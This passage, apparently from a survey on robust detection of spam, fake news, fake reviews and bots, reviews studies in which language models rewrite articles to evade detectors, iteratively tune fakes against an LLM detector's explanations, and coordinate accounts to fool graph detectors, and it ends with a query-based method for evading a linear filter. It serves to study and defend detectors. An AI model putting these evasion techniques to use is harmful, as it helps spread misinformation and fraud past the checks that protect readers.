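The copies also do not always preserve the original's claims. Wu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to check whether each article and its objective version supported each other's central claim, and 86% to 89% of pairs passed. In one of their examples, the original headline says that police have "busted" Barack Obama's daughter, but the article reports that she had left the party before they arrived. The objective version's headline says only that her activities raise concerns. This removes the most clearly false claim, yet SheepDog trains on the rewrite as an equally fake article.

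### How close the test is to a real attack

GPT-3.5 wrote both the training copies and the test articles, so SheepDog might have become robust to GPT-3.5's style more than to changes of style in general. Wu and colleagues offer some evidence against this. When they replaced GPT-3.5 with LLaMA2 in training, F1 on the restyled articles hardly changed on PolitiFact and GossipCop. On LUN, it fell from 85.6 to 81.9, still far above RoBERTa's 52.5.

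The choice of tones made a bigger difference. Wu and colleagues tried four combinations of one reliable and one unreliable tone. On LUN, the two combinations that included "sensational" scored about 86, and the two that included "emotionally triggering" scored about 77. The attack rewrote real news in the style of a sensational tabloid, so the detector seems to have been most robust when trained on similar text. The choice mattered much less on the other two collections.

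Park, Han and colleagues (2024) therefore automated the choice of tones in *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection*. Their method, AdStyle, gives a language model a list of earlier rewriting instructions, each scored by how much it confused the current detector, and asks for instructions that would confuse it more. In each of ten rounds, the model proposes 30 instructions and the program tries them on 30 training articles. The program keeps three that confuse the detector, preserve the articles' meaning and differ from one another. It then rewrites the training set with those three and trains the detector on the result. The instructions soon became strange, such as one for a "chaotic and disorganized tone" and a later one for an apocalyptic tone with elements of surrealism.

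Park and colleagues report AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen fake article as more likely to be fake than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. They rewrote the PolitiFact test articles in the style of four publishers in turn. The average AUC was 0.855 for an ordinary detector, 0.901 for SheepDog and 0.940 for AdStyle. AdStyle's lead over SheepDog was larger, 0.783 to 0.653, when the detectors trained on a tenth of the data. Its lead was smaller when a different language model, Gemini-Pro, rewrote the test articles (0.912, against 0.890 for SheepDog and 0.831 for the ordinary detector).

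In another test, the rewriting model received the article's label and an instruction to evade detection. AdStyle scored 0.946. The ordinary detector scored 0.888, higher than its average against simple imitation of publishers. A general instruction to evade was evidently not a strong attack. The model received no feedback on whether its rewrites had evaded detection, so it could not improve them.

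In all of these tests, the attacker does not adapt to the detector. AdStyle's defender searches for rewriting instructions that fool the detector, but the attacker sends only one rewrite per article. With enough access to the finished detector's verdicts, a sender could run the same search and keep whichever tone worked. Neither paper reports how well SheepDog or AdStyle would withstand such a search.

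### Changing the emotion instead of the publisher

*Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth, 2026) tested SheepDog on a kind of rewriting it had not been trained on. A language model rewrote fake articles to sound positive and real ones to sound negative, with instructions not to alter any facts. The undefended RoBERTa model lost 21.5 points of F1 on PolitiFact and 16.1 on GossipCop, while SheepDog lost 11.5 and 6.4. Training on varied tones therefore gave some protection against a different kind of attack, but SheepDog still lost roughly half as much as RoBERTa.

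They then tested which emotional tone best hides fake news from LLaMA-3.1-8B, used as a detector without any special training. The model had correctly caught 267 of the fake GossipCop articles. It missed 128 of those after a neutral rewrite, compared with 26 after a positive rewrite and 34 after a negative one. The PolitiFact results followed the same pattern on a much smaller scale. This model appears to treat a calm tone as a sign of truth, so a sender could get past it more easily by removing the emotion.

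SheepDog scored an F1 of only 39.6 on neutral rewrites of GossipCop because it labelled most articles fake. It caught 96% of the fake articles but also wrongly flagged 93% of the real ones. The rewriting didn't help attackers, but the detector would be useless to a newsroom that edits its copy with a language model. SheepDog may have taken the rewriter's prose itself as a sign of fakery. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* describes a similar result from 2023, in which detectors labelled real news as fake after a language model had paraphrased it.

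The same caution applies to the restyling experiments of Wu and colleagues. A single F1 score covers both fake articles disguised as reputable news and real articles disguised as tabloid news, but only the first disguise is evasion. People who spread fake news have little reason to rewrite other people's accurate reports as tabloid stories. The second disguise is a useful test of whether a detector would block honest writers with a lurid style, but it gives little indication of how many fakes an attacker could get through.

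Tahmasebi and colleagues' defence, AdSent, uses a language model to rewrite every article in a neutral tone, both in training and before classification. This is cleaning applied to tone instead of spelling. On neutral versions of the PolitiFact articles, AdSent caught 84% of fakes and wrongly flagged 9% of real articles. On GossipCop, it caught 72% and wrongly flagged 11%. It also beat SheepDog on Wu and colleagues' restyled PolitiFact articles, with F1 scores of 84 to 88 compared with SheepDog's 80 to 82.

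That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of neutralising the text, because AdSent's detector is an eight-billion-parameter language model and SheepDog's is the much smaller RoBERTa. AdSent also has to rewrite every article, which adds computation to each decision. Rewriting in a neutral tone seems fairly safe. A misinformation expert compared 10 articles with their neutral versions and found no changed facts. Only about 70% of the negative versions passed the same check, mostly because the model had altered quotations to make them sound negative.

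### Confidence under restyling

A detector whose confidence drops on disguised articles is still useful, because the operator can pass doubtful cases to a person. Singh and colleagues tested whether confidence drops in this way for three language models, LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They had the models classify articles as real or fake without any training for the task, using Wu and colleagues' three collections and four sets of restyled articles.

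They measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The method sorts predictions into ten bands by confidence and compares the average confidence in each band with the share of correct answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$B_m$ is the set of predictions in band $m$, and $n$ is the total number of predictions. If a model assigns 95% confidence to its prediction for every article and 60% of those predictions are correct, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.35.

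On the original LUN articles, LLaMA-3 was right 86.9% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.016. On the most damaging restyled set, its accuracy fell to 37.1%. Averaged over all four sets, its calibration error rose by 0.32, because its confidence stayed high while its accuracy fell. The other two models behaved similarly. Across all nine combinations of model and collection, accuracy on the worst set ranged from 31% to 41%.

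A model that scores below 50% on equal numbers of real and fake articles is doing worse than a coin toss, so the disguise has pushed it towards the wrong answer as well as removing useful evidence. Singh and colleagues did not report errors separately for real and fake articles, but an accuracy of 37.1% means the model got at least a quarter of each group wrong, so both disguises must have worked to some extent.

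An operator would miss most of these errors if they sent only low-confidence cases to reviewers, or if they followed Rusert's suggestion to dismiss a tamper alarm when the classifier is very confident.

Singh and colleagues also tested the four training tones one at a time. Sensational and emotional rewrites raised the calibration error by 0.22 to 0.40, while objective and neutral ones changed it by between −0.03 and +0.10. Tahmasebi and colleagues found that neutral rewrites hid fake articles best. These results seem to conflict, but they can both be right. A neutral tone makes both fake and real articles look real, so overall accuracy and calibration may barely change. A sensational tone makes real articles look fake, which worsens the overall figures but doesn't help anyone spread a fake. The number of missed fakes is what matters for evasion, and neutral rewrites increase it most.

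The study supports only limited conclusions. GPT-3.5 wrote all the restyled articles, and the three detectors are small models from 2023 and 2024. Singh and colleagues also did not run a control task to test whether sensational rewrites make these models less accurate at other tasks, such as identifying an article's topic. They call this the most important experiment still to do.

### When the style stays and the facts change

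Even if a defence against restyling worked perfectly, and the detector gave every version of an article the same score whatever its tone, the detector would still have to tell true articles from false ones. "The factory closed on Friday" is true after some Fridays and false after others, but a detector that has only the sentence as input gives it the same score every time. A detector can identify some implausible claims from their wording, since its model may have learned from its training data that, for example, a country has no elected parliament, but it cannot determine from wording alone which of two plausible claims is true.

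People who lie may reveal it in their writing style. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* that language models don't, because they write in the same style whatever the purpose of the text. Style can help show that a model wrote a text, which is useful against impersonation, but it cannot separate honest uses of a model from dishonest ones.

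A classifier's inability to tell whether a claim is true is less serious for spam. An advertisement for illegal pills is unwanted whether or not the pills exist, and it has to mention them somehow, so the classifier only needs to recognise the offer. A fake news story or a fraudulent invoice may contain nothing unusual except that it is untrue, so detecting it requires evidence from outside the text.

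*RADAR* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that looks for such evidence. One language model, the generator, rewrites real news articles in the same journalistic tone but changes a fact, for example by swapping a name, altering a date or number, reversing an outcome, inventing a cause or adding a made-up detail. The detector, a small pretrained model (DeBERTa), reads each article together with the three most relevant passages from an archive of about 811,000 news articles and classifies the article as real or fake. Training runs for five rounds. After each round, the generator receives written criticism of the fakes the detector caught, including the words that gave them away, and tries again.

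The fake stories used for testing came from a collection by Chen, Huang and Dhingra, in which GPT-4o had introduced errors into NBC News stories from March 2024. Ma and colleagues trained with three generators. The table shows AUC as a percentage.

| Generator used in training | Detector without evidence | Detector with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.7 | 74.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 59.7 | 75.1 |
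| Phi-3.5-mini | 68.4 | 75.6 |

Without evidence, the detector did somewhat better than guessing, but even that may overstate how well it could judge truth. People presumably wrote nearly all the real articles and a language model wrote the fakes, so the detector may have been partly recognising machine writing, as Schuster and colleagues would expect. If a publisher used a language model to polish accurate stories, either machine writing would stop being a useful clue or the detector would flag those stories. Length may have been another clue, since the fakes averaged 53 words and the real articles 41.

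Evidence raised AUC by 7 to 15 points. Adaptive training also helped, since a detector that had evidence but trained on fakes from a generator that never improved scored lower, between 68.3 and 71.4. Ma and colleagues also tested RADAR on fakes by GPT-5.3 Instant, which was not used in training. RADAR scored 69 to 70 with evidence and 60 to 61 without.

An AUC of 75 means that the detector ranks a fake as more believable than a real article a quarter of the time. Better evidence might help more than a better detector. On Chen, Huang and Dhingra's final set of fakes, GPT-4o scored 64.9 with passages from the news archive and 86.1 with Google results. People who checked 100 examples using Google were right 99% of the time, so the necessary evidence was usually available online.

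### An attacker who can also search

RADAR's generator also had access to the archive, but only to passages that served as models of journalistic style. Detectors trained against this generator scored 2 to 10 points higher than those trained against a generator without the archive. The experiment does not show what a real attacker would gain from searching, because the main test was static.

Chen, Huang and Dhingra used GPT-4o as the attacker. It wrote an initial version of each story, then rewrote it over six rounds. In each round it produced eight candidates, discarded any that no longer contradicted the true story, and kept the one that a second copy of GPT-4o, acting as the detector, rated most plausible. The detector consulted the news archive and explained its objections, which the attacker used to plan the next version.

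| Evidence available to the detector | AUC, first version | AUC, final version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 48.8 |
| News archive | 82.4 | 64.9 |
| Google results | 93.1 | 86.1 |

The attacker removed more than half of the advantage over guessing that the detector with the archive had. The defender's figures are much better with Google, but the attacker never received feedback from the Google version. The 86.1 figure therefore measures how well fakes tuned against one detector work against another, and an attacker working directly against the Google version could probably lower it.

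One story shows how the attacker learned. The original reported a low turnout in Iran's parliamentary election, the first since protests over compulsory headscarves. The first fake moved the election to Saudi Arabia, and the detector flagged the lack of an elected parliament there. A later version put the election back in Iran but blamed the protests on fuel prices, which contradicted the archive. By the fifth round, the fake linked the protests to a building collapse in Abadan and moved the vote from Friday to Saturday. The detector's explanation identified both errors, but it still rated the story's plausibility 9.17 out of 10. It produced the score and the explanation in separate steps, and evidently nothing forced them to agree.

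The explanations themselves helped the attacker. After six rounds, feedback based on retrieved evidence had lowered AUC by 6.5 points more than explanations from a detector that had no evidence. An operator could keep the explanations private, which helped in a two-round test. AUC was 82.0 when the attacker got only the evidence-based scores, compared with 76.9 when it saw the full feedback. But fact-checkers publish their reasons so that readers can judge them, and a platform that removes a post may have to explain why.

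An attacker who searches could also choose claims that the detector cannot check, though neither experiment tested this. Ma and colleagues grouped their test articles by how closely the retrieved passages matched them. Where the match was weakest, the AUC was 60.9 with or without evidence. In the other groups, evidence added 9 to 11 points. Someone inventing a story could search first and pick an event that no newspaper has covered, such as a council meeting in a small town.

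Most fraudulent email already makes claims that no news archive can confirm, such as that a parcel is waiting at a depot or that a supplier has changed its bank account. The courier or supplier would know whether the claim is true, but a mail filter usually cannot check with them.

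## Adding evidence from outside the text: senders, accounts and behaviour

A mail filter can check whether a message about a waiting parcel came from a server that the courier allows to send its mail, even though it can't confirm with the courier that the parcel exists. Rewording the message doesn't change the result of that check, nor does it change the age of the sender's account or the number of messages the account sent today. Senders can fake these non-text signals too, but they need other methods, which have different costs.

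### What each signal costs to fake

| Signal | What the filter checks | What an attacker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | whether the server may send mail for the domain | register a domain and publish the right records, once |
| Sender reputation | past complaints about the domain or server | send harmless mail for a while, or take over a sender with a good record |
| Account age | when the account opened | wait, or buy or steal an old account |
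| Posting rate | how much the account sends | send less from each account and run more accounts |
| Links | where a link leads and how new the site is | register another domain, or hide the destination |
| Network position | who follows the account or shares its posts | build up ordinary-looking contacts, or control accounts that have them |
| Images, sound and video | whether they fit the words | find or make material that fits |

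Attackers can fake or hide some of these signals cheaply. Lee (2025), in *Enhancing Phishing Email Identification with Large Language Models*, notes that phishers use free link shorteners to conceal where a link goes. Chen and colleagues remark that a new domain name costs a spammer less than a new server, which suggests that checks on the server are worth more than checks on the domain. Wang, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement*, give a rough ranking of social media accounts by cost, though no prices. Automated bots cost little, accounts that a person and a program run together cost more, and paid workers with credible profiles cost the most.

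Even the price of an account does not determine how much it adds to the cost of each message, because an attacker pays for the account once and may use it many times. If an account costs $C$ and sends $n$ messages before the platform closes it, it adds $C/n$ to the cost of each message. Suppose an account costs as much as 200 rewrites of a message. It adds the cost of 20 rewrites to each message if the platform closes it after 10 messages, but only a fiftieth of a rewrite if it lasts for 10,000, which is negligible to the attacker.

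Relying less on text helps when evading the other signals costs an attacker more per delivered message than rewriting the text does. Language models have made rewriting very cheap, which favours almost any other signal, but the advantage depends on both the price of accounts and how fast the platform closes bad ones.

Some sites deliberately make it harder to post a review. In *Understanding the Yelp review filter* (2014), Kamerer calls what a reviewer must do or spend to post the "signal cost" of a review. Anyone can open a free account on Yelp, but the travel site Expedia accepts hotel reviews only from people who paid and stayed. Kamerer cites a comparison of six travel sites in which those with a higher signal cost had fewer fake reviews. These sites also collect fewer reviews overall, because the requirement deters honest customers.

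### Combining the signals with the text score

The simplest method is to add non-text signals as extra weighted features, as Lowd and Meek's filters did with email headers. Suppose the toy filter adds 1.5 points if a message links to a domain registered this week, adds 1.5 if the sender has sent more than 1,000 messages today, and subtracts 1.5 if the sender has sent mail for a year without complaints. The threshold is still 2.

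| Message | Text | Other signals | Total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten pills offer, new domain, mass mailing | 0 | +3.0 | 3.0 | blocked |
| New restaurant's opening announcement, new domain, mass mailing | 0 | +3.0 | 3.0 | blocked |
| "cheap p1lls click" from a hijacked old account | 2.5 | −1.5 | 1.0 | passes |

The filter now catches the rewritten offer, which contains none of its five words. But it also blocks an honest newcomer and lets through an advertisement that the text score alone would have stopped. The bonus for a good record works like a negative weight for "regards", because an attacker who can obtain it will use it to offset the evidence in the message.

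A filter can also act on non-text signals before it reads a message. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Gmail temporarily limits the rate of mail from a server whose IP address has no matching entry in the domain name system (DNS), and of bulk mail that fails an authentication check. The sender receives an error code identifying the requirement, so both honest companies and spammers can fix their settings.

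A third method is to give a language model all the evidence at once. Lee put the subject, sender address, body and links of each email into one prompt and asked the model to classify the email. The best of four models, Llama-3.1-70B, classified 97.2% of emails correctly and wrongly flagged 4.7% of legitimate mail. Lee didn't test the prompt without the sender and links, so the experiment doesn't show how much they contributed. The sender types the address in the "From" line, just like the rest of the message, so it counts as outside evidence only if the mail system has verified it.

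### The Yelp study

Research on fake reviews shows how much the usefulness that text features appear to have depends on who wrote the fakes. In 2011 Ott and colleagues paid anonymous online workers $1 each to write 400 flattering reviews of 20 Chicago hotels, and compared them with 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels. A linear classifier using words and word pairs separated the two groups with 89.6% accuracy.

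Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013), in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, tried the same method on reviews from a commercial site. Yelp's software hides reviews that it rates as suspicious, but anyone who scrolls down can still read them. The researchers collected 64,195 reviews of hotels and restaurants in the Chicago area, of which Yelp had filtered about 14%. They trained and tested on equal numbers of filtered and unfiltered reviews, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

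A classifier using words and word pairs reached 67.8% accuracy on restaurant reviews and less on hotel reviews. Using only positive reviews of popular hotels, to match the earlier study more closely, made little difference. A classifier trained on the paid-for fakes was right about only 53% to 55% of the Yelp reviews, so it had learned almost nothing useful about them. The paid workers used noticeably different words from real guests, perhaps because they knew little about the hotels and had no stake in the result. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two vocabularies, was 0.274 between the paid workers' reviews and real guests' reviews, but only 0.118 between filtered and unfiltered hotel reviews on Yelp.

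Mukherjee and colleagues then turned to the reviewers and computed five features for each:

- The largest number of reviews posted in one day. Three-quarters of the reviewers with a filtered review had posted six or more in a day, while 90% of the others had never posted more than three.
- The share of ratings with four or five stars. It was above 80% for most of the filtered reviewers and varied widely among the others.
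- The average length of their reviews. The filtered reviewers wrote much shorter ones.
- The distance between their ratings and other people's ratings of the same business.
- The greatest similarity between any two of their own reviews, which is high for people who reuse their text.

The table shows accuracy as a percentage.

| Features | Hotels | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|
| Words and word pairs | 64.4 | 67.8 |
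| Behaviour | 83.2 | 82.8 |
| Both | 84.8 | 86.1 |

The paper's headline figure of 86% for behaviour comes from combining behavioural features with words. Two of the five behavioural features, average review length and similarity between reviews, also come from the text, although they describe a reviewer's whole output and not one review. Average length mattered most, and dropping it from the combined set lowered the result by 5.1 points for hotels and 4.3 for restaurants. Similarity is described as the next most important feature, but the share of positive ratings ranks second in the paper's results. A reviewer with a language model can write 200 words as easily as 100 and can avoid repeating earlier reviews, so length and similarity are now among the easiest features to fake.

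A more basic problem is that nobody knows which of the Yelp reviews were fake. The labels come from Yelp's own filter, so the 86% accuracy measures agreement with that filter. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the labels are trustworthy because filtered reviewers behave so abnormally. But they also think Yelp probably filters reviews based on reviewers' behaviour, in which case the same correlation would appear whether or not the reviews were fake. Any fake reviewer who behaved well enough to get past the filter is labelled genuine, so a classifier trained on this data learns to let such reviewers through.

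Using equal numbers of filtered and visible reviews also makes the result look better than it would in practice. The reported precision and recall for restaurants imply that the combined classifier flagged about 16% of the reviews that Yelp had left visible. In the real mix, where only about one review in seven is filtered, roughly half of the reviews it flagged would be ones Yelp had left visible.

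*Fact or Factitious?* (2020) later found weaker agreement. It used 156,692 Yelp reviews, again half of them filtered, and combined words with features such as the most reviews in a day and the average review length. The reviewer features were the most predictive, but every kind of classifier tried was only about 70% to 73% accurate. The study left out similarity between reviews and distance from other people's ratings, but dropping either had lowered Mukherjee and colleagues' results by less than 2 points, so the omission probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The reviews also came from different places, and Yelp may have changed its filter in the meantime.

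### Text and behaviour under the same attack

The Yelp reviewers weren't responding to either classifier. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) comes closer to a direct comparison. It trained three detectors of automated Twitter accounts: one on post text, one on behaviour and one on both. It then rewrote the bots' posts to match people's typical use of links, hashtags, mentions and capital letters. F1 here runs from 0 to 1.

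| Evidence | F1 before rewriting | F1 after rewriting every post |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.733 | 0.644 |
| Behaviour | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Both | 0.932 | 0.927 |

The behavioural detector's result didn't change because none of its features depends on the text, so it doesn't show how hard behaviour is to fake. The last row is more informative. The combined detector benefited from the text features when the text was unaltered, and lost only 0.005 under attack. Even then, it did slightly better than behaviour alone, which is a reason to keep the text features but give them less weight. However, the attack was mild. It adjusted only four surface habits, and a full rewrite might have lowered performance more.

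*BotMoE* (2023) tests detectors against an attacker who can also change the account. The researchers replaced a growing share of the bots' features in a test set with those of real users. When all the account metadata was replaced, a detector that relied on it fell from 76.75% accuracy to 35.93%. A result that far below one half suggests that the detector missed nearly every bot and was right only about the real users. A text-only detector also fell below 50% when all the bots' text came from real users.

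BotMoE, which combines text, metadata and network links, lost 9.9% when the attacker replaced the text and up to 23.9% when the attacker replaced the other signals, presumably because it relied on them more. These are worst cases, since few bot operators could give every account the profile and contacts of a real person, but they show that behavioural signals are vulnerable too. The flat line in the 2026 experiment would also have fallen if the attacker had put any effort into faking behaviour.

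*What Does the Bot Say?* (2024) used language models to make bot accounts look more human, changing text in some versions and network links in others. The accuracy of two existing detectors fell by 10.9% and 7.7% on average, while that of a group of language-model detectors fell by 2.3%. The group used posts, metadata and network structure, but its models were also much larger, so the mix of evidence may not explain the smaller drop. The detectors in the group that used ChatGPT were also more robust to ChatGPT's edits than to those of another model, LLaMA2-70B, which suggests that an attacker would do better to use a model that the defender doesn't.

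### Sender authentication

For email, the best-established non-text signal is proof of where a message came from. SPF, the oldest of the common methods, lets a domain owner publish a list of the servers that may send the domain's mail, and the receiving system checks that the sending server is on it. DKIM adds a cryptographic signature that the receiver can verify with a key published by the domain. DMARC ties these checks to the address the recipient sees and lets the domain owner specify how receivers should handle mail that fails.

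Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (2023) reported that the number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received fell by 75% after Gmail began to require some form of authentication. Google then announced stricter rules from February 2024 for bulk senders, meaning those who send more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Valimail, which sells authentication services, cites Google's figures for the results in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a fall of 265 billion in 2024, and 50% more bulk senders had begun to follow recommended practice.

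All these figures count unauthenticated mail, not spam. The number can fall because Gmail rejects forged messages, because honest companies set up the records they lacked, or because spammers set them up too. Only the first reduces spam. A spammer who registers a domain and publishes an SPF list can keep sending the same spam as authenticated mail. Google says that the first requirement helped to block billions of malicious messages "with higher precision", but its figure of 75% doesn't measure that. The 265 billion messages equal about 18 days of the unwanted mail that Gmail was already blocking in 2023, which SiliconANGLE reported as nearly 15 billion messages a day.

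Authentication does make one kind of fraud harder. A criminal can no longer type the courier's address into the "From" line, and has to use a similar-looking domain or get into the courier's own system. Authentication also ties reputation to the sender, because complaints about an authenticated domain count against whoever controls it. A spammer then has to buy a new domain each time the old one gets a bad reputation, so the spammer's costs again depend on how many messages get through first.

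### Captions that don't fit the footage

With video, a defender can also check whether a post's text, sound and pictures match. Makers of low-effort fake news often take existing footage and add a false caption and voice-over. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied two collections of short videos in *Exposing Cross-Modal Consistency for Fake News Detection in Short-Form Videos*. They found that the text of fake videos tended to fit the sound closely and the pictures poorly, while the text of real ones fitted the pictures better.

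Their detector learns to score how compatible each pair is (text and pictures, text and sound, pictures and sound) and uses the scores to classify the video. It correctly classified 86.7% of the videos in a Chinese collection and 85.0% in an English one. Removing the component that computes the scores lowered accuracy by 1.8 and 3.0 percentage points. Removing the training on restyled versions of the text lowered it by 2.2 and 4.0 points, so protection against rewriting contributed at least as much as the compatibility scores.

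No attacker in these tests tried to match the footage to the story. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that a false story whose parts all agree may get through. To fake this signal, an attacker has to find or generate suitable footage, which becomes easier as video generators improve, much as language models made rewriting easier.

### Accounts that share real news to hide fake news

Network position looks expensive to fake because it depends on what many other people do. Some fake-news detectors exploit this by representing a platform as a graph in which a line joins each user to every post they have shared. A graph neural network then works out a description of each post by combining its own text with descriptions of the people who shared it. In simplified form,

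$$h_v^{\text{new}} = \sigma\bigl(h_v \oplus \text{AGG}(h_u : u \text{ shared } v)\bigr)$$

where $h_v$ and $h_u$ are the lists of numbers that describe post $v$ and user $u$, AGG combines the users' numbers (for instance by averaging), $\oplus$ joins the result to the post's own numbers and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The network updates the users in the same way from the posts they shared. A post therefore looks more suspicious if the people who shared it also share a lot of fake news.

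An attacker can exploit this without changing the fake story or adding to the accounts that shared it. Suppose five accounts have shared a fake story, and each has shared only one other story, also fake. If each account then shares three true stories, the proportion of fakes among their other posts drops from 100% to 25%.

Wang and colleagues tested this indirect attack on news from PolitiFact and GossipCop as shared on Twitter. Their attacker knew which type of network the platform used, but not its weights, and practised on a surrogate. It could see who had shared what, and could make its accounts share more posts but not delete old shares. It controlled three groups of accounts, which the researchers picked from real users in the data:

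| Type of account | How they chose it | Accounts, PolitiFact | Accounts, GossipCop | New shares each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | had shared one post | 100 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Part-automated | had shared more than 10 | 50 | 500 | 3 |
| Paid worker | had shared more than 20, all real news | 20 | 100 | 5 |

For PolitiFact, the attack could add a total of 350 shares to a graph that already had over a million. A reinforcement-learning program for each group chose which account should share which post. All three programs gained a point when the surrogate misclassified the target and lost one when it didn't, so over many rounds they learned to work together.

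The next table shows the percentage of targeted fake posts that three common kinds of network labelled as real after the attack. "Random" means the accounts shared posts at random. The error rate without an attack covers all posts, real and fake.

| Network | PolitiFact: no attack | Random | Planned | GossipCop: no attack | Random | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 14 | 14 | 33 | 16 | 6 | 21 |
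| GCN | 13 | 45 | 92 | 17 | 28 | 64 |
| GraphSAGE | 20 | 13 | 28 | 12 | 25 | 36 |

GCN did badly because it takes a weighted average of a post's neighbours, and a few unusual neighbours can shift that average a lot. GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, held up better. The attack also worked in reverse, causing GCN to label 89% of the targeted real posts from GossipCop as fake. Someone could use this to suppress a true story.

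The success rates may overstate the attack's effect, because they count every targeted post that the network got wrong after the attack, including any that it would have got wrong anyway. The attacker may therefore have caused little of GraphSAGE's 28% on PolitiFact. Wang and colleagues also report that the attack fooled GAT on 33% of the PolitiFact fakes it was least sure about and 18% of the rest. Since 33% is also the main result, the main results may cover only borderline posts. Even so, a rise from 13% to 92% is far too large for these problems to explain.

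With the same allowance, accounts of the paid-worker type, which had good histories, did better than the other two types. On PolitiFact, 20 of them working alone fooled GCN 86% of the time, compared with 82% for 100 bots. Popular posts were harder to disguise. When 10 paid-worker accounts attacked GCN, they succeeded with 30% of the fakes that fewer than 10 people had shared, but with only 6% of those that 100 or more had shared. The weakness on posts with few shares matters because every post starts out that way, and the best time to stop a fake is before it spreads.

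The platform in this experiment never responded. Wang and colleagues suggest training on simulated attacks and watching apparently good accounts as closely as suspicious ones, but they tested neither idea.

### Borrowed histories and missing ones

Mukherjee and colleagues chose their five features partly because they record past behaviour, which a spammer cannot undo. But a spammer can switch to an old account bought or stolen from somebody else, and so gain its age, contacts and reputation. A message from a hijacked company mailbox passes SPF and DKIM because it comes from the company's server. If a filter rewards good records, then the better an account's record, the more suspicious a message from it can be and still get through, as in the last row of the toy example. An operator can limit the damage by not letting a good history cancel strong evidence in the message, or by looking for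 a sudden change, such as a quiet account that starts sending hundreds of links.

Attackers can also escape a bad history by opening a new account. A filter that relies on history has to treat a throwaway account and an honest newcomer alike on their first day, because they look the same. Kamerer showed how Yelp handled this by comparing filtered and visible reviews of restaurants and religious organisations in Chicago. The wording and star ratings hardly differed between the two groups, but the reviewers did.

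| Restaurant reviewers | Visible reviews | Filtered reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of friends on Yelp | 112 | 7 |
| Average number of reviews written | 210 | 10 |
| Had posted a profile picture | 93% | 35% |

The pattern for religious organisations was similar. Filtering may cause some of the gap, since people whose reviews nobody sees will attract fewer friends. But Yelp says in an explanatory video that it tries not to highlight reviews by users it doesn't know much about, and at the time it recommended only about 75% of reviews. Many of the hidden reviews must have come from ordinary customers who wrote one or two and saw no reason to add a photograph. Kamerer points out that Yelp can accept a small share of mistakes, but each review matters very much to a business owner.

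If an operator instead judged newcomers mainly by their text, attackers would use new accounts for everything, and text is what they can change most easily. Limiting how much a new account can send seems a better compromise. A new customer rarely needs to post more than a few reviews in the first week, but a spammer limited to that many would need hundreds of accounts to post a thousand. The limit keeps $n$ in the earlier formula small without blocking anyone for being new. It suits email less well, because a new business may have good reason to write to all its customers at once.

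Better signals also require more surveillance. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that Yelp could draw on internet addresses, locations, session logs, clicks and mouse movements, none of which outsiders can see. These might well be harder to fake than star ratings. But a behavioural filter needs records of everyone who posts, kept long enough to show a pattern, while a word filter needs only the review itself. Most of the people recorded are honest. In Mukherjee and colleagues' collection, Yelp had found nothing wrong with about 86% of the reviews.

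## Hiding or randomising the features and the decision

Mukherjee and colleagues had to infer what Yelp's filter measures because Yelp doesn't publish its method. Many other operators also keep their filters secret, because a sender who doesn't know what a filter measures can't easily tell what to change. Feature hiding covers both this secrecy and randomisation, in which the features or the decision rule vary from one message to the next.

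### What a defender can conceal

A defender can hide which features the filter uses, each feature's weight, and the filter's decision on a particular message. An attacker who knows the toy filter's five words but not their weights may disguise "click" when disguising "pills" would help more.

It is hard to hide which words a filter uses, since anyone can guess that a spam filter has learned "pills". Behavioural features are easier to hide because outsiders can't see which clicks or session records an operator keeps. The filter's weights stay secret only while it runs on the operator's own servers. If it runs in a browser or on a phone, an attacker can take the program apart and read them. Hiding verdicts also affects honest senders, because a business can't fix a problem with its invoices if it doesn't know they are going to spam.

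The case for secrecy is that it forces the attacker to use test messages and time. The delay helps most if the operator retrains the filter before the attacker finishes searching. Lowd and Meek leave open how much an attacker's knowledge of the current filter would help against a later version.

The argument against secrecy is that secrets leak, and the operator may not notice. Biggio and colleagues contrast "security by obscurity", which relies on keeping a system's details from the attacker, with "security by design", which means anticipating attacks and preparing for them before the system is used. They recommend assuming that the attacker will learn as much as is realistically possible. An operator can still hide the weights of a well-designed filter, but should first test it against an attacker who knows them. Otherwise, the filter may seem strong only because its weights are secret,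 and a single leak could expose that.

### Finding a cheap evasion with test messages

Lowd and Meek's work on reverse engineering shows that an attacker can evade a linear filter while knowing little about it. They assume the attacker has one spam message, one legitimate message that passes the filter, and a way to see its verdicts. The attacker tries to get the spam through by changing as few words as possible.

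The attacker starts with the legitimate message and treats every difference between it and the spam as a change. The search then has two steps:

1. Undo each change in turn, and keep it undone if the message still passes.
2. Try to replace any two remaining changes with a single new one, and keep the replacement if the message still passes.

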